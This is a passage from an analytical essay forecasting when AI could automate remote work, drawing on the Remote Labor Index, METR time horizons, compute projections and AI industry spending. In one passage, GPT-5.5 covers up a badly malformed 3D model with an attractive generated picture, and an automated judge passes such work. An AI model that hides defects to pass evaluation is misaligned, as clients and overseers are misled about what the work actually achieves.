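Even on these pessimistic curves, the need for reliability adds years rather than decades to a forecast. With a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon has to double about six times before the agent is 99% reliable at tasks it now completes half the time. That takes about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did when Ord wrote, but only two years at the recent pace of four months. With k at 0.6, it takes about ten doublings, or almost three and a half years at the recent pace. Reliability would add decades only if the doublings slowed down or real jobs were much harder than the tests.

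Many jobs also don't require 99% reliability. Ord reads METR's data as showing that people succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and a little over 20% of 12-hour tasks. Employees are still useful because someone usually notices a mistake before it does much damage.

AI agents could catch and fix each other's mistakes. If a second agent fixed four out of five of the first one's fatal mistakes, and the failure rate were constant, a 12-hour horizon would become 60 hours and success on a 40-hour task would rise from 10% to 63%. This assumes that the second agent can see mistakes that the first one missed. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A second copy of the same model may therefore fail in the same places, and a different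 model or a person would be a better check.

### Which obstacles have shrunk

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts on various websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He was skeptical of faster progress partly because there was no large collection of recordings of people using computers to train models on. Since then AI has become much better at long tasks on a screen. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores predictions about what AI would not manage in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. These results show that models can keep going for a long time, but they are little evidence of how well models would do office work, because the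 games have fixed rules and don't involve working with colleagues.

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that memory could still delay AGI, because the notes a model writes to itself may not adequately replace learning. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034.

Patel now predicts earlier dates. In an October interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he said AI that matches people in every area of thought was "a couple years away". The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a more recent essay in which he predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is a higher standard than learning a job as easily as a person does, which he had predicted for 2032.

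In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi includes Patel among the people who reconsidered their timelines after METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi thinks many of them should have done so months earlier. Patel may therefore have changed his date more because of the prospect of AI speeding up its own development than because of progress on learning from experience. Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade in October 2025, before any of the 2026 results, so we can't infer from it what he thinks of them.

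## What tests of real work show

In April 2025, Erdil noted that there was no benchmark of remote work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, released one on October 28, 2025. *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best score was about 16%.

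### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they received and added a few from other sources, for a total of 240. Each project consists of a brief, any files the work requires, and the finished product that a professional delivered. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours and charged an average of $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991.

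Three judges compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it passes. The AI's work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Judges have up to 20 minutes for each comparison but take 11.4 on average, and they stop early if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

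The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work failed, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the judging was accurate. They re-examined all the work that judges had passed. They also checked 50 random projects for work that judges had wrongly failed, and found none. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

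A perfect score would also be better than human performance, because each project is judged against one professional's finished work, and another freelancer with the same brief would probably do worse some of the time.

### What kinds of work are missing

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to clients, working in a team or using a client's live systems. They also left out long-term contracts and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These rules exclude nearly everything the analyst in the previous section did during her month. Skeptics expect the excluded work to be the hardest part of remote work to automate, so an agent with a perfect score might still be unable to do many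 office jobs.

Other exclusions make the test harder than the real market. The researchers left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and back-end programming because judges couldn't easily assess it in a web browser. A score of 16% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of remote work, or even freelance work, that AI can do.

### From 2.5% to about 16%

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced passing work on six low-priced projects, worth $1,720 altogether, or 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, judges found poor quality in about 46% of the work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

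Scores rose slowly at first, and the best published score was only 4.2% before the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update. The update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 8.3% and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5's score is 15.8% on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but 16.1% in some reports, including Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that judges had assessed only 218 of the model's projects when the US government restricted access to it. Passing 35 of 218 projects gives 16.1%, and passing 38 of 240 gives 15.8%, so the lower figure probably includes the 22 missing projects, which would mean that three of them passed.

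The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work and says that no client would accept any of them as finished. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company to match a recorded voiceover. The newer models' animation was smoother than earlier models' and matched the audio better.

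Later models appear to have no published scores on the Index. The closest substitute is Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of professional tasks in 55 sub-industries. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. We can't compare these figures with the Index because the exam uses different tasks, all with outcomes that are easy to verify.

### Why people still do the judging

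Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened both versions of a project and inspected them as a client would. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, as human judges had. When they then tested it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share human judges passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the share human judges passed.

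An architecture project asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a badly malformed 3D model and covered this up by making an attractive picture with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. AI agents are bad at using 3D software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker leaves in.

This is a problem for training AI as well as testing it, since such a judge would reward models for work that only looks good. But the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. Training may be able to use a judge that can distinguish better work from worse, even if it can't identify work that is good enough to sell.

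### How much of the rise came from the setup

The agents also had much better tools and more resources in July than in October. In October they could spend up to $30 per project on AI usage, but they spent $2.34 on average. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, for tasks that needed it, a powerful graphics chip. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

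Nobody can say how much of the rise came from these changes, because no model on the leaderboard was tested under both setups. Setup clearly matters, though, since in the first round GPT-5 passed two projects when it controlled a computer through the screen and four when it typed commands.

A better setup is still an improvement, since employers would use it too, but much of the gain may come only once. Developers can't repeat the step from having no reviewer to having one, so a forecast that treats the whole rise as a steady trend is probably too fast. Fable 5's $150 cost limit is also three-quarters of the median project's price, so at the limit a client would save little on a typical project even if the work passed.

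### Extending the trend

A success rate can't rise above 100%, so it is better to extrapolate the odds of success, the number of projects that pass divided by the number that fail. The odds were 6 to 234 in October 2025 and 38 to 202 in early July 2026. They grew by a factor of 7.3 in a little over eight months, doubling about every 2.9 months. The table shows when the best agent would reach higher success rates if this growth continued. It also shows the dates if we exclude Fable 5, which makes Opus 4.8 the best model in July.

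| Success rate | Trend to Fable 5 | Trend to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| 90% | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| 99% | September 2028 | April 2030 |

None of these is a credible date for full automation. Removing one model moves the last date by 19 months, and the starting score depends on just six projects. Both trends include the effects of the new setup. The dates also depend on the odds continuing to double at the same pace as agents move from the easiest projects to the hardest. If a tenth of the projects require a skill that AI doesn't acquire for ten years, such as judging how a game feels to play, the score will stay near 90% for most of that time. The test also excludes work with clients and colleagues, so even a score of 99% wouldn't show whether AI can do that work.

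Still, even the slower trend reaches 99% long before Erdil's median of 2045. A defender of that date has to argue that progress on these projects will slow down a lot, or that the kinds of work the Index leaves out will take much longer to automate. The second argument seems stronger, because progress on the Index has sped up so far.

### How METR measures time horizons

Progress looks much faster on METR's time horizon benchmark, which forecasters rely on heavily. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

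METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, people in the original study failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

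GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025. METR has since measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, higher than the 3 hours and 6 minutes reported in May.

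METR estimated in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. The original estimate was seven months, and most later ones were four months. *METR Time Horizons* interprets the January update as growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning becomes a large share of spending on computing power and developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly.

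The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

### Why long horizons are unreliable

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026, because too few of those tasks are long. Most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

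Suppose a test includes 15 eight-hour tasks, and a model has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work. It would succeed on about 71% of the tasks (10 to 11) with a 16-hour horizon and about 84% (12 to 13) with a 32-hour horizon. Doubling the horizon adds only about two successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

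Some forecasters use other measures to estimate how AI performs on tasks longer than those METR could measure. Naam cites a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of AI capabilities to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the past relationship between such an index and time horizons still holds for these longer tasks.

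The same proportional increase in task length adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

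If anything, Fithian's correction makes recent progress look more impressive compared with the pace of 2023 and 2024. Models passed through the easy range between GPT-4, whose time horizon METR put at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly all the growth since early 2025 has been in the range where longer tasks are harder.

METR released a new version of its time horizon tests on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of the release that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment.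 METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

In July, Fable 5 passed fewer than a sixth of the Index's projects. If time horizons applied to all remote work, the best models should have passed at least half, because the median project takes a professional 11.5 hours and Mythos Preview's horizon was already at least 16 hours.

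The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long professionals had needed to complete them, and found that AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. AI couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The researchers concluded that the Index's results can't be converted into a time horizon.

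This contradicts the idea that AI fails at remote work mainly because the work is long. In METR's tasks, length is a good guide to difficulty because the tasks are similar, so a longer one usually has more steps that can go wrong. In freelance work, whether AI can do the job at all seems to matter more than how long the job takes. An agent that can't read a floor plan will fail at both a two-hour architecture job and a 40-hour one.

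The finding weakens forecasts that extend METR's curve from hours to months and conclude that AI will then be able to do any job. But it doesn't necessarily favor slow progress. If missing skills are the main obstacle, an AI model that learned to use design software well might become able to do long design projects almost as soon as short ones, and scores could jump. Length may also start to matter once agents have the basic skills, since most of the work they submitted in 2025 had such obvious faults that judges never tested the agents' reliability.

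Differences in how people time tasks may explain part of the gap. METR bases its task lengths on the times of skilled programmers who don't know the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task at a 16-hour horizon would then take such an expert under two hours. He argues that the real gap is even larger, because data from AI companies imply 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures come from everyday research work, where instructions can be vague and software breaks. Results are improving quickly, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

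### From finished tasks to useful output

Completing more tasks doesn't guarantee more useful output. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

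Those models are now very old, and METR has since tried to repeat the trial. By early 2026 its estimates pointed to a modest speedup, but METR doubted them because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the new trial probably missed some of AI's largest benefits. The original trial is therefore weak evidence that AI slows programmers down today, but better evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. That is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers estimate their own speedup.

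Larger studies find that AI increases output, but by less than it increases activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If coding took a bit over a third of the time behind each release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by about 30%. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests a further limit, which is the time and attention users have for new software.

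The freelance market doesn't show AI simply replacing people either. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. These findings come from a company that sells AI and a platform that sells freelance labor. AI-related projects could also grow while other kinds decline.

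Someone who expects decades can fairly point out that the best measured agent still failed five out of six projects in a test that involved no clients or colleagues, and that even large gains in coding have produced only modest gains in finished software. Someone who expects a few years can reply that 15.8% was more than six times the best score eight months earlier, on work that nobody had simplified into small automatic tests. The next scores should help show which view is closer. The best agent will pass about half of the projects by February 2027 if the faster trend in the table continues, and about a fifth if the slower one does.

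## How much computing power full automation would need

An AI agent that could pass every project on the Remote Labor Index would still need chips to run on. Erdil argues that the first AI able to do all remote work will use at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people it replaces.

### AI's shrinking advantage

Erdil thinks AI models won't beat the brain's efficiency at first. The main evidence is that their speed advantage over people shrinks on harder tasks, from billions of times at arithmetic to less than 10 times at online research. Reasoning models and agents now write many tokens (word fragments) for each token of their final answer or each action they take. AI models also need more examples than people to learn the same thing, which Erdil takes as further evidence.

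AI's cost advantage over human workers may shrink on longer and more varied work. In April 2026, researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding used 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary code reasoning and chat, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. On the Remote Labor Index, which has longer and more varied projects, Fable 5's cost limit was much closer to what a professional charges.

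However, these costs fall quickly once AI can do a task. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill. If office work followed the same trend, an agent that cost as much as a human worker would cost a thirteenth of that a year later. Erdil's claim is only about the first systems, so even if it is true, it could delay automation by just a year or two.

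### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil projects that in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations, if chips keep improving at the present rate. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, so the world's data centers could perform about 10^26 per second. Erdil assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which gives about 10^25 for all the people in the world, a tenth of what the data centers could perform.

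At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-center chips together could perform only about 4 × 10^21 operations per second. One H100, the NVIDIA chip that forecasters use as a standard unit, performs about 10^15, which is also Erdil's estimate for a human brain. By that estimate, the whole stock had the computing power of about 4 million people.

Going from 4 × 10^21 to 10^26 in 20 years requires computing power to double about every 16 months. It has grown much faster since 2022, by 3.3 times a year according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that pace, total computing power would match that of all human brains in 2031 and reach 10^26 in 2033. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% range of six to eight months for the doubling time, which moves the 2031 date by about a year either way. Erdil's comparison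 with the brain therefore supports a date in the 2040s only if growth in computing power slows a lot.

His calculation also requires more computing power than his claim does, because it counts everyone, including children and farmers, while the claim is only about people who do remote work. The table shows when the stock would match each group, starting from NVIDIA's chips at the end of 2024. Its figure of 500 million remote workers, about one worker in seven, is only a guess.

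| Brains to match | Operations per second per brain | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10^13 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Everyone | 10^15 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Everyone | 10^17 | 2035 | 2049 |
| Remote workers | 10^13 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Remote workers | 10^15 | 2029 | 2034 |
| Remote workers | 10^17 | 2032 | 2043 |

Nobody knows how many operations per second a brain performs, or whether AI would need the same number to do the same work. Raising the estimate a hundredfold delays the date by about four years at the faster pace and nine at the slower one. If 10^13 operations per second is enough, the world already has the chips to replace every remote worker and lacks only the software.

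Some smaller adjustments roughly cancel out. Chips can run all week, while a full-time employee works about 40 of its 168 hours, so each chip could cover about four jobs. But Epoch AI assumes that chips running AI models achieve only 5 to 30% of their peak speed. Companies also need chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025, and applying that share to the whole stock of chips would add about eight months at the faster pace.

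More efficient software could make a bigger difference. If it cut the operations needed for a given piece of work threefold every year from the end of 2024, the stock could do the work of all human brains by mid-2028 instead of 2031. Threefold is well below the 13-fold fall in costs, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips. However, software can only make work cheaper if AI can already do it, and AI can't do many remote jobs at any price.

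Operations per second are also a crude measure of how many agents a chip can run. An agent on a long task has to keep a long history in memory, and the chip often spends more time fetching that history than calculating. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power. At those rates, the capacity to run agents doubles in less than six months and computing power doubles about every nine months, which is slower than its earlier trend.

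### Millions of researchers at one company

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a very different figure. They think one leading developer's computing power could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI had the necessary skills.

In their supplement, Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's inference compute, which is enough to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that average gives 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

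The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. Erdil expects that requirement to rise as AI takes on harder work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so 500,000 tokens would take between 5 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^19 in an eight-hour day. Chan and colleagues are in effect assuming that an AI researcher needs 100 to 600 times less computation than Erdil estimates a human researcher uses.

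Their number of tokens may be too low. It counts only what the models wrote during the runs, not what they read, and they might have needed to write more to match an expert's results. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures that seem to come from the same benchmark, in which agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. Input takes much less computing power to process than output, and an agent can reuse some of the processing, but 58 times as many tokens still adds a significant amount of computation.

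The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough computing power to do the work of about 7 million human workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate combined two ways of converting tokens into workdays. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for each workday of human effort, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

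Epoch AI also applied the brain comparison to the same chips and estimated that they would match only about 100,000 workers. It describes this as a 500-fold difference, but its figures imply a 70-fold one. Part of that difference comes from assuming that the brain works around the clock. If it worked eight hours a day, the chips would match about 350,000 workers, and the difference would be 20-fold.

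Even 100,000 is about ten times the number of people who worked at leading AI companies in 2025, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000. On Erdil's assumptions, a company could therefore run a very large AI research staff years before there were enough chips to automate remote work in general. But these calculations use all of OpenAI's inference compute, so the company would have to stop serving its customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a similar objection to forecasts that count cloud companies' chips as available for research, because most of those chips serve paying customers.

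In a newer estimate from October 2026, Epoch AI used memory supplies to calculate that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models. If each agent did as much per hour as a person and ran around the clock, those on the advanced models could do the work of 140 to 720 million full-time workers. That range includes the 500 million remote workers assumed above.

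This estimate gives some support to Erdil's conversion rate of one H100 per brain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.6 to 3.3 times a year, it will reach 135 to 220 million by the end of 2027, or roughly one to seven H100-equivalents for each advanced agent. Epoch AI's 2025 method implies about five workers per H100 at any moment, which now looks high for agents that have to keep long histories in memory.

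But the estimate doesn't support his timeline. If chips shipped by 2027 could run enough agents for most remote work, the main obstacle would be the agents' abilities. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Revenue per chip

Erdil offers a second argument that AI won't use computing power more productively than people do. In April 2025 the world had a few million H100-equivalents, and AI companies earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year, or around $10,000 per chip. That was close to world output per person. He adds that revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though models had improved enormously, and that he wouldn't have been surprised to see it fall by 2030.

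Erdil's figure is easier to test for individual companies than for the whole industry, because many AI chips do other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic used at least 1 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then about $20 billion, or almost $12,000 per H100-equivalent. Anthropic's was about $9 billion, or at most $9,000 per H100-equivalent, so Erdil's figure was still about right.

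It no longer holds for Anthropic. Epoch AI expected both companies to have about four times as much computing power by the end of 2026. If they grew steadily toward that, OpenAI had about 4.8 million H100-equivalents in September, when its reported run rate was $50 billion, or just over $10,000 per chip. Anthropic had about 3.2 million at the end of October, when its run rate was $81 billion, or about $25,000 per chip.

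These chip counts are projections, but Anthropic's spending shows a similar increase. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue per dollar of computing costs rose from 63 cents in 2025 to about $1.70 in that quarter.

Erdil could reply that some of this comes from scarcity. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that shortages will raise the price of the most capable AI, especially for agents working on long tasks. But if higher prices can raise revenue per chip without any change in the work done, low prices could also have kept revenue per chip flat while models improved. When a company pays $5 for debugging that would have cost $75, only the $5 counts as AI revenue. So the old figure of $10,000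 wasn't good evidence that a chip did only as much work as an average person.

### Faster and smarter workers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects that Erdil's argument leaves out AI that is much faster and smarter than any person. He imagines a world where the smartest person is as capable as today's median person and every brain runs 50 times slower. Technology would surely advance much more slowly there. By the same reasoning, AI that ran 50 times faster than people, and was as far above the smartest person as that person is above the median, should greatly speed up many fields.

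AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together they would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people working at normal speed. But each copy could also finish a chain of reasoning in about ten weeks that would take a person ten years, and adding more people wouldn't speed up that reasoning if each step depended on the one before.

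Greenblatt also thinks companies would use scarce chips where speed and intelligence are worth the most. They can already pay extra to run models more than ten times faster. They might therefore automate AI research with very fast and capable systems long before they automated ordinary office work. By the time they automated the last remote jobs, AI would probably be far beyond human level. Comparisons with the average brain are not very useful for predicting this sequence.

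Erdil acknowledges part of this, noting that a company can train a model once and copy it many times, and that it could use its limited chips to replace the most productive workers first. He answered in 2025 that AI already had these advantages and still earned no more per chip, but Anthropic's results have made that answer much weaker. He can still argue that fast-thinking AI would have to wait for experiments, new chips and people. In that case, AI that thinks 50 times faster might speed up research by much less than that.

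## Whether compute, money and data can keep growing

The compute used to train leading AI models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At 4.5 times a year, a thousandfold increase takes about four and a half years. If spending on compute instead grew only as fast as the economy, at 5% a year including inflation, and a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, the next thousandfold increase would take about 18 years.

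If AI's abilities improve mainly because compute grows, AGI is most likely to arrive while compute is growing fast. Someone who expects that growth to slow before AGI arrives should therefore expect a long wait. Basil Halperin, an economist who worked on the paper with Cunningham, calls this "running out of GDP", which is also the title of a paper he had forthcoming as of September 2026.

Training costs show how soon this could happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million. If compute grows 4.5-fold each year, with the same 40% yearly improvement in how much a dollar buys, a leading training run would cost $1 trillion in 2032.

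### How many years a slowdown would add

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress on METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to A^(1 − β) × E^λ, where E is experimental compute, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. A compute slowdown therefore slows the growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

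AI time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of horizons. They estimate that doubling training compute with unchanged methods lengthens the horizon by about 37%, and that doubling experimental compute as well raises the gain to about 85% once the resulting improvements in methods arrive.

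One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens before growth slows.

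One check compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the forecasting model predicts, though the gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. If the forecast includes that shrinkage, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

The model rules out a software-only singularity by assuming that compute is the only input to better methods. Adding human researchers as an input barely changes the result, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AI systems that do research could change it far more, because their numbers might grow much faster than a company's staff. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which Becker also co-wrote, predicted that AI research would be substantially automated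 once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon.

AI has also moved well ahead of the trend that the forecast extends. With a seven-month doubling time, the best time horizon would have been about three hours in March 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours. Reaching 160 hours, or a month of work, would take a little over three more doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen in spring 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. If compute growth had slowed in March 2026 to the 18-year pace above, the model's long-run ratio would imply a doubling time of about 22 months, and AI would reach 160 hours in 2032.

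### When spending would outgrow the economy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). After the companies reported first-quarter results, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) put their planned 2026 spending at up to $725 billion. By the end of October, their guidance implied $720–740 billion for the year, according to Fitzgerald's calculation in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The midpoint is 78% more than they spent in 2025.

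The table shows when this spending would pass various shares of world output, if output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year including inflation.

| Share of world output | Spending grows 78% a year | Spending grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2027 | 2028 |
| 2% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 5% | 2030 | 2034 |
| 10% | 2032 | 2036 |
| 25% | 2034 | 2039 |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in total, including in houses, roads and factories, so the spending in the last row is impossible unless AI transforms the economy first. The present growth rate probably can't last much beyond 2030. The dates are rough because some of this money isn't for AI and other companies are building too. Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

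AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster, which would pay for more chips. So far the effect looks small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, too little to change any date in the table.

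### Whether investors will keep paying

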